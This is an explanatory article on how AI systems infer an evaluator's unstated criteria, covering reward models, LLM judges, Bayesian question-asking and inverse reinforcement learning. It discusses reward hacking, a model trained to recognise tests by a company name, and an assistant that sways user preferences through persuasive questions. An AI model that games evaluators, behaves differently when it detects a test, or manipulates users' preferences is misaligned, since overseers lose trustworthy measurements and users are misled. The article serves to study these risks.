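# Inferring an Unknown Evaluator's Criteria from Limited Feedback: A Dual-Use Capability

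## Evaluators, their criteria and the feedback they give

Criteria inference means working out what an evaluator rewards when nobody has stated it in full. The evaluator may be a person, a script that runs tests, or an AI model that marks another model's work. Its feedback is usually limited, such as a few scores, a comparison between two attempts, or a comment in the margin. Pupils make this kind of inference with a new teacher, and writers with a new editor. AI systems do too, and their developers mostly want them to, because people who ask for help seldom spell out what would satisfy them. But the same inference can also raise a system's score on work that satisfies nobody.

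Developers use evaluators to train AI systems and to test them afterwards. Feedback during training changes the system, while feedback from testing helps a company decide which system to release or buy.

### The goal, the rubric and the scoring rule

An evaluation's intended goal is what the people behind it want it to reward. For example, a company that uses a language model to answer customers' messages wants the answers to solve customers' problems. Nobody has time to check every conversation for this, so the company writes a marking scheme with two criteria, accuracy and politeness. This marking scheme is the written rubric. A second model marks the answers. It gives accurate and polite answers high scores, but it also scores long answers above short ones, which nobody asked for. The scoring rule is the rule this model actually applies, which includes length.

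A polite, accurate, four-paragraph explanation of the refund policy scores well on the rubric and even better under the scoring rule, although the customer has not received the money. It scores higher than a one-line reply confirming that the refund went through this morning, which solves the customer's problem.

Real systems also use criteria that stand in for a goal. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, trained a customer-service model at ByteDance on an AI judge's scores for dialogue quality, policy compliance and correct use of software tools, and later added a penalty for overlong answers. They then measured outcomes closer to the goal in live use, where the share of issues resolved rose by 23.67% on average against the existing system and transfers to human staff fell by 6.6%. Here the scores and the goal moved together,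 but even a criterion that names the goal may measure something else. One criterion in a call-centre rubric in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) is whether the agent resolved the issue, and one of its signs of success is that the customer says "okay" or "thanks" before the call ends, though people also say "okay" when they give up.

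Giving several judges the same rubric is an easy way to measure the gap between the rubric and the scoring rules they apply. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges mark the same simulated support conversations. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of its conversations under the strictest judge and 58.6% under the most lenient. All five judges ranked it first, so they disagreed more about what was good enough to pass than about which model was best. A script that checked only observable facts, such as whether the model had called the required tools, passed another model, Ministral-8B, 86.8% of the time, while the five judges passed it 10.8% of the time on average.

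Part of the gap comes from rubrics that leave the verdict open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost; answer B recommends one way and is short. The rubric lists all four qualities without ranking them, so any verdict depends on a trade-off that the rubric does not specify. If A's two qualities are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin.

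To test how judges handle such cases, Pan and colleagues gave six freely downloadable models the exact result on every criterion and told them to declare no winner when each answer was better on at least one. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases, a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and it always chose the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned deciding by majority. With reasoning switched on, the models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning could not supply a trade-off that the rubric left out. On ordinary text with a rubric that set no priorities, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

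### Reward models and LLM judges

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. The reward is obvious in chess, but nobody can write down a formula for good customer support, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score any new answer. These scores serve as the reward, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

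The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, gives

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer wouldn't change any prediction.

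This procedure does not separate the reasons for people's choices from whatever accompanies them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in the data, so length helps to predict the choice and the reward model learns to reward it. Reward models can also be biased against length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using wrong answers, correct answers of about 170 words, and padded correct answers of about 480. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length, but none of the five did. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised padding so heavily that they scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.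 The support company's marker therefore resembles the older model, and a learner facing an unfamiliar reward model could not safely assume that longer is better.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model whose prompt contains the question, one or more answers and the criteria. It can score a single answer, compare two, or rank several. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LLM judges with reward models, which learn their criteria from training data and usually return only a number. A judge's criteria are in its prompt, where a developer can rewrite them, and the judge can explain its verdict. In one common design, described in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the score combines the answers by weight. If accuracy has weight 3 and politeness weight 1, an accurate but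 rude reply gets 3 out of 4.

A judge can be given criteria in its prompt and still not score by them. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of rubrics, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the descriptions unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict under a different number. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the numbering caused more disagreement than simply repeating the run, and in 30 the difference was more than two percentage points. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own verdicts 97.7% of the time when the numbering stayed the same and 80.8% when it was reversed.

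Goodhart's law applies to any evaluator. In Strathern's version, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The mechanism is fairly well understood for reward models. Early in training, high scores track real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model being trained towards outputs unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, where, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial features come to dominate the score. Reward hacking means getting a high score without serving the intended goal.

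### What each kind of feedback reveals

A learner's chances of inferring the criteria depend heavily on the feedback it gets after an attempt. The table lists the main kinds of feedback, with the support company as the example. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Feedback | Example | What a learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Fail" | Something was missing, but not what; one bit at most |
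| Score | 6 out of 10 | Roughly how good the answer was, but not why; 3.3 bits at most on a ten-point scale |
| Comparison | "B is better than A" | Some difference between A and B counts; one bit at most if ties are impossible |
| Written comment | "Correct, but when will the money arrive?" | Which criterion the answer failed, if the comment is accurate |
| Demonstration | An experienced agent's own reply | This reply beats the others the agent could have written |
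| Document about the evaluator | The marking guide | The stated criteria, before any attempt |

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a single way to interpret most of these. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, so the meaning of the feedback depends on what else the person could have chosen. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a goal in a room with a rug. A person compares two routes to the goal, one across the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. That choice rules out the half of the possible reward functions in which crossing the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both routes reach it. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, including those that never reach the goal, so it also rules out reward functions in which the goal is bad. However, the robot has to guess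 which alternatives the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong conclusion.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examines how the information in feedback affects the speed of learning. In one example, a learner must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S options at each step. If the only feedback is whether the whole sequence is right, the difficulty grows as S^L. Pointing out the first wrong step reduces this exponentially, to S × L. Correcting that step reduces it to L, and showing the full solution makes it constant. With five steps and ten options each, these quantities are 100,000, 50, 5 and 1, though they are rates of growth and not exact counts of attempts.

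*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) found that written critiques made little difference to models' retries unless the critic knew the grading criteria. The study let five models retry questions that required specialised knowledge and measured the share of initially failed requirements that they later met. This share was 36.5% when models started afresh each time with no feedback, 34.4% when they were told only that the attempt had failed, and 36.8% when they received a critique from a model that had not seen the rubric. It rose to 73.8% when the critic had seen the rubric.

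Unlike other sources of feedback, documents require no query. A marking guide, a style manual or a news story about a company's tests can inform a learner before its first attempt. Documents can also be wrong or out of date, and Jeon and colleagues treat even a reward function that a designer has written down as only evidence of the intended one. Language models can absorb such information in training. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studied a model that other researchers had trained on fabricated documents about "Wood Labs", supposedly a company that evaluates AI. The model came to treat any prompt mentioning Wood Labs as a test, even when nothing else in the prompt pointed to one.

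### What counts as criteria inference

More exactly, a learner doing criteria inference has several candidate criteria in view and uses feedback to shift its belief among them. Bayes' rule gives the ideal form:

P(criterion | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | criterion) × P(criterion).

The belief in a criterion after feedback is proportional to the belief before it times the probability of that feedback if the criterion were the true one. When the feedback is a comparison, the sigmoid formula can supply that probability. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) describes a method of this sort, which updates weights on candidate criteria from noisy scores, yes-or-no verdicts or comparisons and never sees the criterion itself. A language model can do roughly the same thing without the arithmetic by guessing a criterion in words and revising the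 guess after a failure. The guess may be about the scoring rule or the intended goal behind it, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the other.

Doing a task well is a different skill from inferring what the evaluator wants. A support agent who solves every problem may score highly without considering the marker. Experiments by Yen and colleagues show the difference between the two skills. On programming problems, a bare failure verdict after each attempt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent attempts, because the model could work out why its code had failed. On the specialised-knowledge questions, the same verdict raised the success rate by about one point on average across six models, which often lacked information about what the marker required. In one task, a model acting as a strength coach for women had to turn down a user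 who played on a men's netball team. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused but still failed five times in a row, because the rubric also required it to give the user's gender explicitly as the reason.

Recognising a test, or evaluation awareness, is also separate from inferring an evaluator's criteria. A model can identify a prompt from Wood Labs as a test without being able to infer what the test rewards. In a conversation that nobody is testing, it can still infer that a customer likes short answers.

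Reading a leaked answer key requires no inference. The key only answers particular questions, whereas a correctly inferred criterion also applies to new ones. But feedback can include part of an answer key. For example, programmers often let a model see which tests its code failed and what output those tests expected.

### A toy game

A small game shows the inference in its barest form. A learner receives a paragraph and rewrites it, trying to meet a hidden criterion. It then receives +1 if the rewrite meets the criterion and −1 if not, and nothing more. The true criterion is one of 16 on a list that the learner knows, such as "contains a metaphor", "contains a dash" or "contains an emoji". All 16 are equally likely at the start, the criterion stays the same from one paragraph to the next, and the replies are never mistaken. The query budget is the number of rewrites that the learner may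 submit. (Jiang and colleagues built their experiments on a version with 50 criteria.)

Suppose the first rewrite contains a metaphor and a dash but none of the other 14 features on the list. A reply of +1 leaves two candidate criteria, and a second rewrite with a metaphor but no dash would identify the right one. A reply of −1 leaves the other 14. If the learner could instead fit all 16 features into one paragraph, it would be certain to get +1 but would learn nothing, so a high score alone doesn't show that the learner has found the criterion.

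The game has an intended goal if the editor who runs it wants paragraphs that readers enjoy and uses a script that checks for metaphors as an easy substitute. A learner that has found the criterion can then write a good paragraph with a metaphor in it or paste the same metaphor into every paragraph, and the script returns +1 in both cases.

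## Asking questions to learn a person's preferences

Each rewrite in the toy game is both an attempt and a question, and the learner chooses the question by choosing which features to include. The slow way is to test the 16 criteria one at a time, first with a paragraph that has only a metaphor from the list, then with one that has only a dash, and so on. This takes at most 15 rewrites, because the last criterion can be found by elimination. The average is (1 + 2 + ... + 15 + 15) / 16, or about 8.4.

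Putting eight of the 16 features into the first paragraph is much faster. A reply of +1 means that the criterion is one of those eight, and −1 means that it is one of the others. Each later paragraph contains half of the remaining candidates, so four rewrites are always enough to identify the criterion.

Asking people questions works the same way, except that people sometimes give wrong answers, some preferences are more common than others, and every question takes up the person's time.

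### Updating a belief when answers can be wrong

Suppose one reply in ten is now wrong. The learner can no longer rule candidates out, but it can still apply Bayes' rule. Each of the 16 candidates starts at 6.25%. The first paragraph displays eight of the features, and the reply is +1. The chance of a +1 is 90% if the correct candidate is one of those eight and 10% if it is one of the others. The learner multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the matching chance, then rescales so the total is 100%. The displayed candidates end up at 11.25% each and the others at 1.25% each.

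After three more rewrites that each split the candidates in half, the best candidate has a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. Repeating all four rewrites and getting the same replies would raise this to 95%, but all four replies match only 45% of the time. In information theory, a yes-or-no reply that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most about 0.53 bits. Finding one criterion among 16 takes 4 bits, so the learner needs about eight rewrites instead of four, and more if it has to be nearly certain.

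Keeping every candidate under consideration also helps in practice. In the game 20 Questions, *CA-BED* (2026) combined this kind of gradual updating with a Bayesian choice of the next question. The combination beat a rival method with both small models used in a follow-up test, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

Bayes' rule also needs a starting belief, called the prior. The toy game starts with equal probabilities because there is no reason to favour one criterion over another. With people, a good prior can save many questions (most travellers prefer cheap flights, for example), but a bad one has to be corrected. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when a chatbot should query its users. The model assumes that the chatbot has the exact distribution of users' preferences, but the paper acknowledges that real systems may rely on incomplete or biased data.

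### Choosing the next question

The standard measure of a question is its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the criterion. For a question q with possible answers a, and a criterion C with possible values c,

EIG(q) = H(C) − Σₐ P(a | q) × H(C | a, q), where H(C) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c).

H is the uncertainty in bits, which is 4 for 16 equally likely criteria and 1 for two. The formula takes the present uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. The idea goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models discover information, still cites that paper.

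The table applies the formula to the first rewrite in the toy game.

| Features displayed | Chance of +1 if replies are reliable | Gain if replies are reliable | Gain if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 6% | 0.34 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 2 of 16 | 13% | 0.54 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 8 of 16 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

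The best first question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict, provided the unpredictability comes from not knowing the person's criterion rather than from mistakes in their answers. Such mistakes widen the gap between good and bad questions. Showing eight features is about three times as informative as showing one when answers are reliable, and almost four times as informative when 10% of them are wrong.

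### When to stop asking

A learner that only maximises information will keep asking questions whose answers don't affect what it should do. Suppose two candidates remain, "contains a metaphor" and "contains a dash", and the learner must submit its final paragraph. Another test would yield a full bit of information, but a paragraph with both meets the criterion either way, so the learner can skip the test.

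Expected value of information captures this. It compares the best decision the learner could make after hearing the answer with the best it could make now. If d is a decision and U(d) is how good its outcome is,

EVOI(q) = Σₐ P(a | q) × max_d E[U(d) | a, q] − max_d E[U(d)].

In the example both terms equal +1, so the question is worth nothing. If the editor allows only one such device per paragraph, the learner has to guess without the test, and its expected score is 0, halfway between +1 and −1, compared with +1 with the test. The question is then worth one point, and the learner should ask it if asking lowers its score by less than that. Valuing questions one at a time can make a learner stop asking too early, though, because two answers may together change a decision that neither would change alone.

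This approach comes from decision analysis. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) describes how an analyst can interview a person about trade-offs, such as how much cost they would accept for a given gain in safety, and build a numerical utility function from the answers. A full interview takes a long time, so Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr's *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000) treats the utility function as uncertain, with a probability distribution over it. Their system chose each question by how much the answer was expected to improve the decision, and it stopped once the expected loss from deciding without further questions fell below a set threshold.

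In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used active questioning to learn reward functions for robots. Their system showed a person two ways for a simulated car to drive and asked which was better. It chose pairs for which either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining reward functions. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced Generative Active Task Elicitation, a framework in which a language model asks about a person's preferences in ordinary language, so nobody has to write down the possible questions beforehand.

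Recent benchmarks distinguish how useful a question is from how much information its answer provides. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) hides facts from a model, some of which would tell it more about the situation without changing the best plan. The paper also discusses an earlier benchmark, built on a game with a hidden board, in which asking more informative questions did not by itself improve play.

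Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models stop asking questions at the right point, using tasks with exact answers. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the missing preference, the model should ask. Other tasks leave the group's objective open. Still others set constraints that no option can meet, and in those the model should propose the cheapest permitted change. The 4,320 tasks came in matched pairs, so acting was right in exactly half of them.

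GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, made the right choice 92.57% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on the rest. Claude-5-Sonnet also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on tasks where it could have acted.

Much of this seems to come from skipping the check. On a subset of the tasks, Li and colleagues specified the exact form of the answer, which raised GPT-6-Astra's accuracy from 92.59% to 94.58%. When they also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, its accuracy rose to 97.59%. Claude-5-Sonnet's accuracy rose from 85.74% to 94.21% with the same two changes.

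The benchmark uses a strict version of the stopping rule that leaves out probabilities and the burden of asking. A question is necessary if even one possible preference, however unlikely, calls for a different apartment. Under expected value of information, a learner would often be right to skip the question and risk a wrong choice, so the benchmark would count some sensible behaviour in ordinary conversation as a mistake.

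### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

The choice of questions also matters to developers who train reward models, because they pay people to compare thousands of pairs of answers. A common approach is to ask about the pair whose difference in score is most uncertain. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) point out that this wastes labels if the aim is only to predict which answer people prefer.

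Suppose the reward model estimates that answer A leads answer B by 3 points, give or take 2. The whole range is above zero, so A is almost certainly the preferred answer. For another pair, the estimated lead is 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. This range is narrower but includes zero, so either answer could be the preferred one. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated lead from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result for the person to compare. The results here are −1 and 0.3, so it picks the second pair.

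The reduction in labels can be large. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d independent pairs in which all the true leads equal 1 except one, which has a small value ε. Asking about the widest range spreads the labels almost evenly, so the number needed grows as d/ε². Their algorithm drops each pair once its preference is clear, so the number needed grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest lead of 0.1, these quantities are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

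On a public dataset of comparisons collected by Anthropic, the algorithm predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives over 50 runs. It also did best on average when the resulting reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers, although some of the confidence intervals for its advantage included zero.

But the algorithm spends most of its effort on near-ties. That suits Zhao and Jun's goal of getting every pair right. If the goal is to give people good answers, near-ties matter least, because the slightly worse answer is almost as good as the better one. A learner guided by the value of information would leave many such pairs undecided.

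### How well language models update and ask

To measure how well language models learn a preference, researchers need a task in which they can calculate the ideal answer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which flight the simulated traveller chose. For each feature, the traveller may have no preference, or a strong or weak preference for high or low values. This gives 624 possible travellers, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The model doesn't ask the traveller any questions, so the task tests only how well it updates on observed choices, which inverse reinforcement learning also uses as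 evidence.

After five rounds, the Bayesian Assistant predicted the traveller's choice among new flights 81% of the time, up from 58% after one round. Guessing would give 33%. The best of eight language models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, and several barely improved after the first round. People who took the assistant's place for 48 of the travellers reached 47%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

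The training results are likely to stay relevant for longer. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on the choices of a perfect assistant that always knew what the traveller wanted, and trained separate copies on the guesses of the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong in early rounds. The copies trained on Bayesian guesses did better, ending at 68% to 76%, compared with 53% to 62% for those trained on perfect answers. A plausible reason is that a perfect answer in the first round can't be based on evidence, because there is none yet. Training on such answers would teach a model to commit early, while training on Bayesian guesses would teach it how much confidence the evidence supports.

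*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these models, Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the copy trained on perfect answers. When the Bayesian-trained copy was wrong, it tended to pick the Assistant's second choice over its third, as an approximately rational chooser would. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read each copy's belief about the traveller from its internal activity. The copy trained on perfect answers held more information about the traveller than it used in its recommendations, so its weakness was partly in learning the preference and partly in acting on it.

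Updating beliefs seems to carry over to new tasks more easily than asking questions does. After Qiu and colleagues trained models only on flights, the models' accuracy at recommending real products in a simulated shop rose from 43–59% to 69–73%. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian agent that also chose its own questions, always picking the one with the highest expected information gain, and found no comparable transfer to a task left out of training. This may be because the update rule is the same in every task, whereas a good question depends on the candidates in that task.

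In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask questions without calculating information gain. They started with written profiles of film viewers and had a larger model remove one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and write the question that would recover it. They then trained a small model, Gemma 7B, to reverse the process by producing the next question from a partial profile. The model learned to begin with genre and era and leave special effects for later. This order roughly follows the halving strategy, since an answer about genre usually divides viewers more evenly than an answer about one director.

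To test it, the researchers let the model ask a simulated viewer up to ten questions, then compared the profile it assembled with the original. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The simulated viewer was itself a language model that looked up each answer in the original profile, so the result shows that the model can recover preferences already written down. Real viewers may be harder to question because they can misunderstand their own tastes or lose patience.

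*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) studies real people and a preference that is harder to learn. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals, and the system then predicted their choices on ten more pairs. It scored every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It started with weights learned from a panel of AI judges and adjusted them to each researcher. A prediction counted only if it stayed correct when the two proposals swapped places, and choices the researcher had made confidently counted for more.

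The system scored 0.693, and the best of the eight alternatives scored 0.642. Five of the alternatives gave a language model the comparisons or a description of the researcher drawn from them, and three learned a numerical model of each user's preferences. Putting the 15 comparisons straight into GPT-5.5's prompt scored 0.479, about what random but consistent choices would score. But the system's starting weights and shared rules alone, without any information about the individual, scored 0.680. The 15 answers therefore added 0.013, or about one prediction out of 70.

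The answers in the toy game may have added so little because they carried too little information to identify a researcher's tastes. If a researcher could give each of six criteria one of five weights, there would be 15,625 possible tastes, and identifying one would take about 14 bits of information. Fifteen comparisons with one answer in ten wrong provide at most 8 bits. With so few answers, the system has to rely mostly on its prior, so it will serve researchers with ordinary tastes better than those with unusual ones.

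### Preferences that form during the questions

People often form or change their preferences while answering questions. Someone who has never compared a two-hour saving with a $200 fare may work out which matters more only when they see both on the screen. Bayes' rule as used so far assumes instead that the person has a preference before the first question and keeps it until the last.

Qiu and colleagues found something consistent with this when they replaced the simulated travellers with 500 people. Each person stated their preference on each feature and then chose among three flights five times. Their choices did not always match their stated preferences, and every model predicted them much less accurately than it had predicted the simulated travellers' choices. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy also fell, and the language models trained to imitate it were more accurate than it was, probably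 because they allowed for inconsistency that its exact rule treated as impossible. The mismatch between stated preferences and choices could come from inattention, from features that the form left out, or from people changing their minds as they chose.

A learner can partly distinguish between these explanations by asking the same question twice. If the preference is fixed and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the two answers will agree 82% of the time, whether the second comes a minute or an hour later. If the preference is changing, agreement will fall as the time between answers grows.

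A learner should weight all answers equally if the person's preferences are fixed and the mistakes are random, but should trust recent answers more if the preferences are changing. Fan and colleagues' system adopts a new rule about a researcher only if the rule improves its fit to the stored comparisons without making a correct prediction wrong. This protects the system against careless answers, but would also make it slower to adapt if the researcher's taste had changed. The worst choice is to rule out a criterion completely. If a learner has reduced the probability of "contains a dash" to zero and the editor later switches to that criterion, no evidence can raise the probability again, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

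### A criterion that is not on the list

The halving strategy fails if the editor's actual criterion is not on the learner's list. Suppose the editor rewards paragraphs that contain a question, and this is not among the learner's 16 candidate criteria. Some of the learner's paragraphs will happen to contain a question and some won't, so the editor's replies will look normal. Each reply still removes half of the remaining candidates, so after four rewrites the learner has one candidate left and is completely certain of it, even though it is wrong.

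One remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these". A paragraph with all 16 features then has some value as a test, though it would have none if the list were complete. If there is a 10% chance that the true criterion is missing, it can yield up to 0.47 bits, because with reliable replies a −1 would prove that the list is wrong.

Most of the methods above make no such allowance. Zhao and Jun's guarantees assume that some setting of the reward model matches people's true preferences. Fan and colleagues use six fixed criteria, though they add conditional rules that can capture a researcher who values novelty only in certain kinds of proposal. In their study, two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and a system with these rules recovered more of the disagreement than one that could only change the weights. But the rules use only evidence from the proposals, so they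 would miss a preference for working with a particular colleague.

Written comments are a better source of new criteria, because a reviewer can mention something that nobody thought to ask about. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a rubric from reviewers' margin comments on documents. The model then used the rubric to predict the comment on a given passage. Where the prediction differed from the real comment, another step revised the rubric by adding a missing criterion, splitting a broad one or merging duplicates. For research proposals, ten rounds expanded the rubric from five criteria to nine. The additions included whether a literature review compares the papers it lists, and what reviewers praise.

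Across nine tasks, an AI judge scored how well predicted comments matched the actual ones, and the average out of 10 was 2.90 with no rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after revision. Most of the gain therefore came from the first draft. The average also overstates how well the method works on real feedback, because in seven of the tasks the researchers had generated the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a definite set of criteria to find. In one of these, on cybersecurity, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. In the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, the total gain was 0.42 for research proposals and 0.73 for student essays. Real reviewers may apply their criteria less consistently, or comment on things that no reusable rubric would predict.

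### Questions that steer the answer

The wording of a question can change the answer. Suppose a support agent asks "Did that solve your problem?" and 95% of customers whose problem is solved say yes, but 70% of the others also say yes out of politeness. If half of all problems are solved, a yes raises the probability that the customer's problem was solved from 50% to only 58%. A learner that assumed the usual 10% error rate would put it at 90%. The answer provides less than 0.09 bits of information about whether the problem was solved, about a sixth of what a neutral question with 10% errors would provide.

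This kind of steering is a measurement problem, and a learner that knows how people respond to the wording can correct for it. The learner could also ask about something that politeness affects less, such as whether the refund has arrived.

The harder problem arises when a question changes the preference itself. An assistant that asks "Wouldn't you rather save money?" may persuade some travellers to care more about price. It can then predict their choices more confidently, so if its designers measure success by how well it predicts later choices, persuasion will look like good elicitation. The formula for expected information gain avoids this only if C stands for the preference the person had before the question, which designers can no longer observe after the assistant asks it.

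The choice of options can steer people even without persuasive wording. Fan and colleagues also tested their system with 20 researchers who explored proposals over several rounds. When its ranking of two proposals disagreed with a simpler one and the researcher engaged more with one of the two, they favoured the system's choice 68% of the time. But earlier interactions shaped the pool of proposals in later rounds. A researcher who opened two proposals on error correction might then see more of them and open those as well. The engagement figures therefore can't separate how much the system discovered researchers' preferences from how much it narrowed them.

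Simulated users cannot show whether a question's wording steers preferences either. The viewer in Montazeralghaem and colleagues' experiment answers every question from a fixed profile, so no wording can change its preferences. To detect steering, an experimenter would have to ask randomly chosen groups of real people differently worded questions and see whether their later choices differ.

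## Recovering criteria from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning

A learner that asks no questions can still infer what people want by watching what they do, as the models in Qiu and colleagues' flight task did with travellers' choices. Booking a flight is a single choice, but most work takes several steps, some of which matter only because of what they lead to. For example, a support agent may look up an order only because paying a refund requires it.

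Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its main difficulty, that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

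### The inverse problem

The person or machine under observation, called the demonstrator, moves between states by taking actions. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Rewards count for less the later they come, at a rate set by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total is the return:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ...

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Ng and Russell's problem is to find a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal.

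In a simple example, a refund request can be new, checked or closed. The agent can close a new request at once or check the order first. After checking, the agent pays the refund, which closes the request. An observer sees the agent check first every time. The agent's actual reward is 2 for paying a refund, 1 for closing a request at once and 0 for checking, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Checking first therefore returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for closing at once. The observer does not know these numbers, and at least two other reward functions also fit the behaviour.

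| Reward function | Check | Pay refund | Close at once | Return from checking first | Return from closing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 18 | −18 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

The zero reward fits because it makes every policy optimal, including this one. The shaped reward seems to describe an agent who loves checking orders and hates paying refunds, yet it produces the same returns as the actual reward. It comes from giving each state a potential Φ, here 20 for "checked" and 0 for the others, and adding a shaping term to the reward for each step:

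γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping adds 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 to the reward for checking and subtracts 20 from the reward for paying the refund, which falls from 2 to −18. Over a whole case, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, after discounting. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping always leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves it unchanged. They also proved that no other change preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

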